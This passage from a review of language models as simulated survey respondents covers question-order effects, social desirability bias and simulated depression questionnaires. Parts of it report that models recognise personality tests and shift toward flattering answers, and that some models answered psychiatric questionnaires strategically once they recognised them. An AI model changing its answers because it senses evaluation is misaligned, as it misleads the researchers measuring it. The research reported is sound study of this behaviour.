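Armstrong also examined the models' internal activity and found that nearly all of the effect passed through a single signal shared by questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing that signal left at most 17% of the effect. The effect therefore looks more like a general response to having said yes or no than like a person being reminded of something relevant. Content still played a part, because how similarly the model represented the answers to two questions predicted the effect of one answer on the other. The experiment also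 forced answers that the model might never have given itself, and Armstrong notes that such answers may have different effects.

*CAPE* (2025) gave models a personality test with their earlier answers in view and arranged the questions at random, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. Earlier research had found that question order hardly affects people's scores on such tests. It also hardly affected the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait. All four models are old by now, so which ones were sensitive to order matters less than how much models of the same period differed.

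### A Korean media survey and an American housing experiment

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested question order in a complete simulated survey. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 36 questions from the Korea Media Panel Survey in a single reply for each of 1,141 personas. It did this three times with the questions in a fixed order and once with them shuffled separately for each persona. The table shows the percentage of personas using each service in the first fixed-order run and in the shuffled run.

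| | Real survey | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Streaming video | 89.2 | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| YouTube | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Short-form video | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Messenger | 92.5 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Paid subscription | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Average error (points) | | 16.8 | 14.8 |

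Shuffling lowered the average error by two points, but only because of the improvement on short-form video. Across the other seven services, the average error rose from 14.0 to 15.5 points.

Most of the changes were too large to be noise. Five of the eight were statistically significant, and four of those exceeded 2.8 points, the largest difference between any two runs in the same order. On short-form video, 32% of personas changed their answer when the order changed, compared with 14% when the questionnaire was repeated in the same order. In the fixed order, this question came immediately after those on streaming and YouTube, which Kim and Cho suggest may partly explain the low figure. They had no human group that answered in a random order, so it is unclear whether Koreans would have changed their answers too.

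*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) randomised the question order for its human respondents in a housing experiment. On a scale from 1 to 4, 843 Americans rated how strongly they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from home, and half rated the near site first. Support was lower for the near site, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

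Of eight open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result, with an extra drop of 0.242 among owners. Cai and colleagues found that this figure shifted by 0.367 between the two orders. Since the two orders had equal numbers of simulated sessions, the extra drop works out at about 0.06 when the near site came first and 0.43 when the far site did, so the average was close to the human result but neither order's figure was.

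The shift among the real respondents was only 0.036, not distinguishable from zero. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were, but it probably was. Going by their confidence intervals, the gap between the two shifts is nearly three times its standard error.

Earlier questions can also stop a model from answering. When Cai and colleagues placed other survey questions before the housing ones, Mistral 7B completed only 171 of the 720 sessions. The only personas with complete answers under every version were Democrats, so dropping the failed sessions would have reduced a national sample to Democrats.

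### Asking questions in batches

Some researchers want earlier answers to influence later ones, because a person's answers are related. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, used language models to predict real respondents' answers to four large surveys from each person's demographic profile and some of their other answers. They grouped questions on similar topics into one prompt, starting with those most similar to questions the person had already answered. Compared with asking one question per prompt, this raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of known answers. The average error fell in all 48, and the prompts used about 58% fewer tokens.

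The gains were modest. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on the World Values Survey, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 54.3% with one known answer per question. In the models studied most closely, batches of 8 to 16 questions worked well, but accuracy levelled off or fell in very large batches. It worked better to group questions by topic and start with the easy ones than to group or order them at random.

The improvement from batching could come from the model's own earlier answers, from additional real information about the person, or from both. When ten questions each brought one known answer, every prediction could draw on all ten. Li and colleagues did not separate the two influences. The order that predicts best also differs from the order in which people took the survey, so a batch arranged this way is unsuitable for studying human order effects.

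### Memory or repetition

In a longer survey, an agent needs a way to remember its earlier answers. In a comparison of four memory designs on surveys of 10 to 100 questions, two reached 98% internal consistency. One included the full record of earlier answers in each prompt, and the other included a summary, which used a third as many tokens.

A conversation can be expensive because it normally sends its whole history to the model again with every question. In Li and colleagues' World Values Survey data, the instructions and the information about a person take about 491 tokens and each question takes about 71. At those lengths, a hundred questions would need about 56,000 tokens in separate prompts, 7,600 in a single prompt and 406,000 in a conversation, before any discount for repeated text.

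Without memory, a simulated respondent might report having no children in one answer and describe a daughter's school in another. Memory prevents such contradictions, but a score of 98% means only that the answers fit together, and people's answers often don't. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reports that attitudes were already much more tightly linked in the personas of 28 models than in real Americans. More consistency would make such personas even less like people.

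A simulated respondent can also give consistent answers by copying its earlier ones. Suppose nine questions are unrelated, but each answer repeats the previous one with probability 0.6 and is otherwise drawn at random from the same distribution. Neighbouring answers then correlate at 0.6, answers two questions apart at 0.36, and answers four apart at 0.13. The average correlation is 0.27, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77. This is above the common threshold of 0.7, even though the questions do not measure a shared trait.

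This example also suggests how to detect copying. A researcher can shuffle the questions separately for each persona, as Kim and Cho did, and check whether the correlation between two answers depends on how many questions came between them. The correlation should stay about the same at any distance if the answers reflect a lasting trait, but it falls with distance if they are copied. People's answers also show some of this decline, so the comparison should again be with a human sample that answered in shuffled order.

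### An experiment that would show human-like order effects

The experiment would start with about 40 pairs of yes-or-no questions, written after the model's training ended so that it cannot recall the results. Some pairs should be on related subjects, where order is likely to matter, and others on unrelated ones. A thousand people would answer them, half in each order. Researchers would build a persona for each person from earlier data and test it in both orders, in a running conversation, with the answer labels swapped in half the runs.

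Researchers should first check that the personas' pooled answers vary about as much as people's, and stop the test if nearly all the personas give the same answer. The simulated shift for each pair of questions should then match the human shift in direction and size. With 500 people per order, chance moves a human shift by about three percentage points, so researchers would need a second human sample to show how close a match is possible. If the order of a pair doesn't affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's, and swapping the labels should change little.

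The share of differing answers should also be the same in both orders, apart from chance, and should match the share among human respondents. The match with humans matters because simply repeating the earlier answer also satisfies the QQ equality, as the 0.30 in the Clinton–Gore calculation showed.

A final control would replace the first answer with its opposite, as in Armstrong's design. If this changes the second answer as much when the two questions are unrelated as when they are related, the model is reacting to the word "yes" or "no" rather than to the subject. Until a model passes such a test, questionnaire designers still need human respondents to find out whether one question will distort answers to the next.

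## Social desirability

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to claim habits that others admire and keep quiet about those that others would disapprove of. Language models also favour socially approved answers, but a model has no reputation to protect, so methods that make people answer more frankly may not work on it.

### Why people shade their answers

In 1960 the psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale of 33 statements to measure this tendency. Many describe virtues that hardly anyone can honestly claim, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who agrees with many of these is probably flattering themselves on other questions too, and researchers can adjust for this. The scale is poorly suited to a model without a persona. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) keeps only 16 of the statements, because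 the others describe feelings, thoughts or events that do not apply to a model.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided social desirability bias into self-deceptive enhancement, in which people sincerely believe a flattering picture of themselves, and impression management, in which they knowingly present themselves to others as better than they are. A promise of privacy can reduce only impression management.

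Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. They concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that respondents shade an answer only if they have an audience in mind, believe that it could learn their answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some harm from giving a different one. The audience may be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the government or the respondents themselves. The same question can therefore bias answers in opposite directions. For example, people may hide racist views or exaggerate them, depending on whether their social circle approves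 of such views.

Voter turnout is unusually well measured because American officials record who voted. *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2009) cites an election study in which 78% of participants said they had voted in 1976, but official records confirmed it for only 61%. Some of the difference comes from missing records and from people misremembering.

Holbrook and Krosnick used the item count technique, also known as a list experiment, to estimate how much people shade their answers about voting. Interviewers read one group a list of four things, such as owning a gun and going to the cinema, and asked how many applied to them, but not which. Another group heard the same list plus voting in the 2000 presidential election. The averages were about 2.4 and 2.9, and the difference implied that 52.4% had voted. Of the people asked directly, 72.0% said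 they had voted. In online surveys the two methods agreed to within about three points, perhaps because no interviewer was listening.

Indirect questions make estimates much noisier. The standard error of the telephone estimate was 11.7 points, so the gap of almost 20 points is barely distinguishable from chance. A direct question to 175 people has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If people overstate turnout by 7 points, the direct question will typically be off by √(7² + 3.4²) = 7.8 points, which is still a smaller error than that of the list with twice as many respondents.

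Seven percentage points is a realistic size for social desirability bias in human surveys. Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions over 30 years of research and found that the bias is usually below 10 points. On average, people overstated turnout by 7 points (though the interval includes zero) and understated having sold their vote by 8. They found almost no bias in answers about racial, religious and sexual prejudice.

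Another indirect method, randomised response, has people toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 80% say yes, the true figure is 60%, but no single "yes" reveals whether that person's true answer is yes. But Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found in nine surveys that respondents were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure properly.

### Three reasons a simulated answer looks too good

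A simulated respondent may give a socially desirable answer because instruction tuning rewarded such answers regardless of persona. It may also be accurately imitating a person who misreports to look better, since the training text contains many examples of this. The human benchmark data may have the same bias, in which case a model can match them only by reproducing it.

The effects combine in the comparison that researchers usually report:

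simulated − benchmark = (simulated − truth) − (benchmark − truth)

Turnout in 1976 was 78% in the survey and 61% in the records. Assuming the records are right, a simulation in which 90% of respondents voted would be 12 points above the survey but 29 points above the true rate. A simulation in which 61% voted would match actual behaviour but appear 17 points too low when compared with the survey.

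Because people shade their answers toward socially approved ones, a model that gives approved answers more often than people do is even further from the truth than from the survey. A model that gives them less often could be closer to the truth than the survey is. That is possible for turnout, but the gaps between models and people are often much larger than the shading that Blair and colleagues found.

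Whether a simulation should match what people do or what they say depends on its purpose. A campaign planning for the number of ballots needs to know what people do. A pollster extending a long-running series needs to know what people say, since the earlier results contain the same social desirability bias. A designer pretesting a questionnaire also needs the simulation to reproduce this bias, including how it changes when the survey moves from the telephone to the web. Correcting simulated answers with interviews, as in prediction-powered inference, moves the estimate towards what the interviewees say, including any social desirability bias in their answers.

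Opinions cannot be checked against an official record. The nearest equivalent is what a person would say with no audience. Blair and colleagues assume that each respondent has one true answer, which may not hold for the ambivalent people Zaller and Feldman describe.

The four conditions could help distinguish imitation from a preference trained into the model. A persona imitating someone who shades their answers to look good should be more likely to claim it voted when talking to an interviewer than when filling in an anonymous form, and more likely if all its friends vote. A trained preference should affect every persona in much the same way, whoever receives the answers.

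### Recognising a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's answers can depend on whether the purpose of the questions is recognisable. They gave models with no persona a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They varied the number of questions per prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. People generally approve of high scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and of low scores on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed.

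GPT-4 gave fairly neutral answers when it was given one question at a time, but when it was given twenty at a time, its scores on all five personality traits shifted in the socially desirable direction.

| | One question per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
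| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |
| Average | | | 1.20 |

A shift of 1.20 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98, but that figure compares one question with ten, and GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 in the same comparison. Older models shifted less, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

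Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models inferring that someone is evaluating them. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. A larger batch could also change answers for other reasons, such as each answer influencing the next. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when it saw only one question, which is good evidence that recognition matters.

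The researchers also tested whether the models were simply agreeing with more statements, the bias described in the section on answer order. On the standard test, agreeing raises the trait score for some statements and lowers it for others. The researchers wrote one version in which agreeing always raised the score and a second in which it always lowered it. If agreement explained the whole shift, most scores in the second version should have moved in the disapproved direction. They still moved in the approved direction, but by only 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 in the first version and about 1.2 on the standard test. If agreement adds to the shift in the first version and subtracts the same amount in the second, the pull towards approved answers is the average of the two shifts, about 0.85, and agreement accounts for about 0.3. This split is rough, because a model that misreads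 negated statements would also show a smaller shift.

These models are long obsolete, but the result points to a drawback of putting a well-known questionnaire into one prompt as a battery.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to study faking by job applicants and others. They created 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer the same test twice as each persona. One prompt told the persona to answer as honestly as possible, and the other told it to make a really good impression.

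For each persona and trait, the shift is

Δ = score when faking − score when honest

and the effect size for a model is

d = average of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a move towards the approved end. If faking raises conscientiousness by 1 point on average, and the rise varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2. A rise of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 also gives 2. A large d can therefore mean either a large shift or a small one that hardly varies between personas. It is not comparable with the figures from Salecha and colleagues, who divided by the differences between people.

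When the models rated 60 statements one by one, all nine shifted significantly on all five traits. Okada and colleagues then presented the same statements in 30 pairs and asked the models to indicate, on a seven-point scale, which statement better described the persona. The statements in each pair concern different traits but are almost equally desirable.

| Statement | Desirability (1–9) | Paired with | Desirability (1–9) |
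|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others. | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure. | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party. | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy. | 6.45 |
| Keep in the background. | 4.70 | Do not like poetry. | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces. | 1.00 | Dislike myself. | 1.02 |

A persona trying to impress gains nothing by choosing one statement over the other. The desirability ratings came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than people, but the two models' ratings of a sample of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

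This forced-choice format makes scoring harder. If each choice gave a point to one trait instead of another, every persona would have the same total, and no persona could score high on every trait. Okada and colleagues avoided this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the trait levels most likely to produce a whole pattern of answers.

The format worked well against faking. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait still showed a significant shift, although some models still had a noticeable tendency to fake. However, the estimated profiles matched the personas' intended profiles less closely. Most correlations stayed above 0.5, and some of the decrease may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

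This experiment measures how much a model's answers can shift when it is told to flatter, not how much it flatters unprompted. A model that already inflated every persona's answers under the honest prompt would have little room to shift, so its d could be small despite the inflation. The correlation with the intended profiles would not reveal the inflation either, since adding the same amount to every persona's score leaves a correlation unchanged.

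Forced choice also suits personality tests better than opinion polls. A test writer can find many equally admirable statements to pair with one about respecting others, but a pollster asking whether people favour admitting more refugees cannot replace "no" with an equally respectable answer.

### A list experiment on the models themselves

Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, applied the item count technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Each model saw four scientific statements, two true and two false, and reported how many it agreed with. In half of the runs, the list also contained a sensitive statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified". Chupilkin ran each version 100 times and gave the models no persona.

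When asked directly, Claude rejected all the sensitive statements, and the other two models accepted only the one about mass surveillance. With the lists, all three appeared to agree that mass surveillance can be justified, and Claude and Gemini also showed some agreement with statements about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the west did not change the counts, so a longer list does not by itself raise the count.

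Chupilkin interprets this as approval that direct questions miss. That may be right, but the control statement is plainly false, whereas a claim that something "can sometimes be justified" is easy to accept when read literally. A better control would be an equally vague claim about something harmless. People are also franker in a list experiment because the researcher cannot identify their individual answers, but this privacy may not matter to a model. The method does show that a question's form can change which statements a model seems to endorse. Researchers could try it on simulated respondents, since large samples of them are cheap.

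### Rewording questions from an election study

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested remedies using ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and health insurance. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini each simulated 5,441 respondents, described by eight characteristics, including party and ideology.

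Five people first labelled the most socially approved answer to each question. They initially agreed on seven of the ten, and after discussion on nine. The researchers then calculated a signed desirability gap:

D = (simulated score − human score) / range of the scale

For a question with unordered options, the score is the share of respondents who choose the approved option, and the range is 1. If 70% of simulated respondents and 50% of real ones want more spending on health insurance, D is +0.20. For an ordered scale, the score is the average position on it. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the researchers also report, D gives the direction of the error.

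All three models leaned towards socially approved answers on average, by 0.22 for Llama 8B, 0.12 for Llama 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama 70B's figure is low partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, so the table uses the absolute gap. Negative changes are improvements, and an asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
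|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap with the original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Change with third-person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Change with third-person wording alone | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Change with reversed questions (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Change with instructions to be logical and objective | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
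| Change with a promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

The most dependable remedy was third-person wording, which asks how "this respondent" would answer instead of what "you" think. However, it removed only about a fifth of the gap for Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini and did not help Llama 70B. Neutral wording, which avoids words such as "good" and "bad", added little on average.

Chapala and colleagues suggest three reasons why the third person might help. The model may treat the question less as a test of itself, it may no longer tend to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a person to predicting one. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ahnert and colleagues' prompt, which casts the model as a political scientist, also relies on this switch to prediction.

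The promise not to judge made GPT-4.1-mini's gap a third larger. Surveys include such promises to encourage franker answers, so the gap should have shrunk if the model were accurately imitating people who shade their answers. The increase fits a trained preference better, although the researchers used only one version of the promise. The same prompt also asked for honest and sincere answers, and they suggest that such a request may make a prompt look more like an evaluation.

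Reversing the questions roughly halved the shift for Salecha and colleagues, but it made matters worse here. One reason is that opinions are hard to reverse. One question originally described families in which the man works and the woman looks after the home, and its reversed version described couples who share both jobs. Someone could reasonably approve of both arrangements.

Rewording also helped some questions more than others. With GPT-4.1-mini, the full rewording improved both the match with human answers and the desirability gap on four of eight questions in the 2020 survey, and on the same four in 2024. On ten World Values Survey questions asked in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, it improved both measures in all three countries for only two questions, one on strong leaders and one on the environment versus the economy. On government surveillance, simulated respondents chose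 the approved answer less often than real ones in all three countries, so a correction that assumes they choose it too often would make that result worse.

The tendency of models to give socially desirable answers has other exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 greatly overstated doubts about vaccine safety in Huang and Lee's experiment, and simulated patients tend to report too many symptoms.

### Rating ideal families

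Social desirability can also affect how much weight a model gives to different facts. In a vignette study, respondents rate short descriptions of invented people or situations whose details vary at random, which shows how much each detail matters to them. For *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek the descriptions of families that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated by how ideal the families seemed.

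The models matched people on the direction and order of the main effects. Both rated families higher when they had better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But the models put too much weight on harmony and respect, treating them as decisive in whether a family was ideal. The variance of their ratings was also lower, at 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and they did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's answers.

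This limits the earlier argument that comparing two conditions cancels a model's bias. If a model exaggerates the value of respect, the error is in the difference between the conditions, and a simulated experiment will overstate how much respect matters to people.

### Approved answers and left-leaning answers

On all nine questions with an approved answer, liberals gave that answer more often than conservatives did. A model could therefore have a positive desirability gap simply because it leans left. There is separate evidence that models lean left. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) cites research in which models gave more weight than people to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and larger models differed more from people.

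Voting results are a useful comparison because neither major party's candidate is the socially approved choice everywhere. *ElectionSim* (2024) reports votes simulated with GPT-4o-mini for six states in the 2020 election. The model overstated Joe Biden's share by 2 to 8 points in five states and understated it by 2 points in Ohio. The largest errors were in West Virginia and Indiana, which Donald Trump won easily, so some of the apparent lean towards Biden may be a tendency to predict closer results.

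Chapala and colleagues measured how politically divided each question is by subtracting the conservatives' score from the liberals'. The difference was between 0.44 and 0.60 on seven questions, but only 0.18 on drug addiction and 0.05 on the roles of men and women. If a leftward lean caused the desirability gap, the gap should be largest on the most divided questions. But GPT-4.1-mini's gap was only 0.05 on gun laws, one of the most divided questions, and 0.30 on drug addiction.

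On drug addiction, 79% of liberals and 62% of conservatives gave the approved answer, or about 70% of people overall. A gap of 0.30 means that practically all the simulated respondents gave it. A political lean cannot fully explain this, because even an all-liberal sample would reach only 79%. But a model that gives each persona the typical answer for its group would also reach 100%, because most people on both sides gave the approved answer. Suchecki and Florès found this kind of over-determination, which requires no preference for approved answers.

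The question about men's and women's roles helps separate a pull towards approval from a pull towards typical answers, because the approved answer is unpopular. Most people said that the traditional arrangement makes no difference, and only about 5% gave the approved answer, that it is worse. GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents almost never gave that answer, which fits a pull towards typical answers and shows no sign of one towards approval. Llama 8B's gave it about 29% of the time, compared with 8% among real liberals, which is far more than politics or typical answers would explain. One question cannot settle the matter for either model, and a different panel might not see "worse" as the approved answer.

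A proper test would need many more questions, chosen so that the socially approved answer is not always the liberal or most common one. Some should have an approved answer that is more common on the right, which may be true of questions about churchgoing or patriotism in conservative towns. Others should concern admired habits not tied to either side, such as giving blood, and some should have an approved answer that most people reject. A left-leaning model would err in the liberal direction throughout, and a model that gives typical answers would exaggerate the majority answer. Only a model biased toward socially approved answers would choose them even when they are conservative or unpopular.

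Researchers should also run the questions on the same model before and after instruction tuning, which Chapala and colleagues did not do. If the bias towards socially approved answers appears only after tuning, developers could offer survey researchers a version without it, trained to predict what people say. If the bias is present before tuning, it probably comes from the training text, where people present themselves at their best, and less tuning would not remove it.

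## Measuring depression in simulated respondents

Depression questionnaires ask people to admit to something many would rather hide, so they have the same problems as other sensitive questions. Researchers can check answers about voting against official records, but there is no similar record of who is depressed. In a simulation, it is also unclear whose depression the answers would describe.

### The PHQ-9 in people

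The PHQ-9, the nine-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire, is one of the most widely used measures of depression. Respondents report how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: little interest or pleasure in things, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day". Totals of 5 to 9 indicate mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 to 27 severe. A total of 10 is the usual threshold for a possible diagnosis. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about death and self-harm.

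The evidence that the PHQ-9 is valid comes from outside the questionnaire. People with high scores are much more likely to be diagnosed with depression in a clinical interview. The illness also plausibly causes the answers. For example, depression disturbs someone's sleep, they remember the bad nights, and they tick "nearly every day". If they recover, they sleep better and their answer changes.

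The Patient Health Questionnaire has weaknesses even when people answer it. Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, examine a mismatch between its instructions, which are about how much problems have bothered people, and its answer options, which are about how often. Someone who sleeps badly every night but has stopped minding could reasonably answer either 0 or 3. Some people also hide symptoms because of stigma, and others exaggerate them, for example to support a disability claim.

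The way a survey is conducted can also affect depression scores. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, calculated average PHQ-8 scores from NHANES, a US government health survey. The average rose from 3.14 just before the pandemic to 3.97 in 2021–2023, but the survey had also switched from interviewers to a questionnaire that people completed privately on a computer. Some of the rise probably reflects franker answers. The human benchmark scores may therefore be too low, especially in older data.

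### What a simulated score could refer to

If a simulated respondent scores 17 on a depression questionnaire, the score could reflect the state the researcher wrote into the persona, such as "moderate depression", or the model's own tendency to answer such questions in a certain way regardless of persona. Pooled with thousands of others, the score could also contribute to an estimate of how common depression is in a population.

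These readings need different tests. If the answers are read as the persona's state, they should match what the researcher specified. To measure the model's own tendency, the researcher has to remove the persona and see how the model answers without it. A population rate has to match a survey of that population. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating success on one of these tests as evidence for a different reading.

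### Models answering for themselves

The Beck Depression Inventory, which dates from 1961, has 21 groups of four statements. The first group ranges from "I do not feel sad" (scored 0) to "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it" (scored 3). Total scores range from 0 to 63.

*On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4's depression score averaged 2.4 at temperature 0, 4.4 at 0.5 and 11.8 at 1.0. A single run that scored 53, in the range for extreme depression, accounts for almost all of the last figure. The mean and standard deviation suggest there were five runs, so the other four would have averaged 1.5. A person whose score jumped from 2 to 53 between two sittings would need urgent attention, but random sampling is enough to explain such a jump in a model.

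In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave the inventory to three models, one question at a time. Each persona was only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson", so the scores mostly reflect the models' own tendencies. Qwen 2.5 72B scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for a mild mood disturbance and Llama 3.1 70B in the range for moderate depression. The researchers then reversed the order of the options and renumbered them, so that 3 stood for the healthiest answer, and converted the scores back to the original scale. GPT-4o mini and Llama dropped into lower severity categories, while Qwen's score rose slightly.

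A small preference for the last option could make depression scores higher in the usual order than in the reversed order. Suppose a model with no symptoms picks the last option 10% of the time regardless of its content. In the usual order that option scores 3, so over 21 questions the preference adds an average of 0.1 × 3 × 21 = 6.3 points. In the reversed order the last option scores 0, so the preference adds nothing. The researchers changed the position and the number together, so the experiment cannot show which one affected the models' answers.

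*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) treated models as therapy clients. According to The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all exceeded the human cut-offs for several psychiatric conditions, and Gemini scored the maximum of 72 on a scale of trauma-related shame. But when the researchers presented a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the test and answered strategically. The paper does not argue that the models literally experience trauma.

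A model answering a depression questionnaire as itself has no past two weeks to report on, so its scores cannot be accurate or inaccurate. They still matter to anyone simulating patients, because the tendencies that produce them can also affect the answers of every persona the model plays.

### Patients with a stated severity

The most thorough test of simulated patients, *The Average Patient* (2026), had 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, fill in the PHQ-9 as a person living with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. Each model did this 50 times per severity, with the questions in random order, and 50 more times with a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The human benchmark was 41,714 adults in NHANES.

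The researchers propose an *average-patient hypothesis*, which holds that a model given only the name of a condition and its severity answers every question at the level typical for that condition and severity. All nine PHQ-9 questions ask about core symptoms of depression, so the model should give them all the same score, about 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe.

| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 band | Total if all nine answers are at that level | Median simulated total |
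|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The first three medians are above the band named in the persona. The totals still exceeded the mild band 94% to 98% of the time when the researchers tested two models without the label "mild depression" and described only a mild effect on daily life. They ran this check because the label is a diagnosis, and people with a diagnosis usually score at least 10.

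A wrong total score is fairly easy to correct, but errors in the answers that make up the total are harder to fix. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both score 18, and a model answers 2 to every item.

| Symptom | Ana | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad sleep | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Appetite | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | 3 | 0 | 2 |
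| Trouble concentrating | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **18** |

Ana feels worthless but eats normally. Ben cannot sleep, eat or sit still, but does not think badly of himself. A clinician would probably ask them different questions. The gaps between their answers add up to 14 points across the rows, whereas two runs of the model give identical answers. Both people have reason to have every symptom the model reports, but its answers resemble neither person's.

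The researchers compared each model's answers with those of real people who had the same total scores, because the models' higher totals would by themselves produce fewer "not at all" answers. For totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" 0% to 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for people. At least 99% of simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, while about half of real people did. The row-by-row difference between two answer sheets was 3.0 to 8.6 times smaller for the models.

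NHANES surveys the general public, and patients might have more uniform symptoms, so the researchers also used the PHQ-9 answers of 2,359 older people in rural China who were entering a depression trial. Those patients reported all nine symptoms even less often than Americans with the same totals (2.5% compared with 5.0%).

The models do not say yes to everything either. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, they reported fainting spells 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. Fainting is not typical of patients with such complaints, so the models usually left it out. This fits the average-patient hypothesis and is the clinical version of the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found in opinion surveys.

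### Which symptoms go together

Among people with the same total score, some symptoms still tend to occur together. Someone with one bodily symptom, such as tiredness, is more likely to have another. *The Average Patient* measures how closely the pattern of these links matches the one in NHANES, with 1 a perfect match. Samples of real people scored 0.53 to 0.77, and the models scored 0.13 to 0.61. When the researchers added random noise until the models' answers varied as much as people's, the match fell to between 0.01 and 0.12. A researcher who raises the temperature to get more varied patients can therefore expect the links between symptoms to become less realistic.

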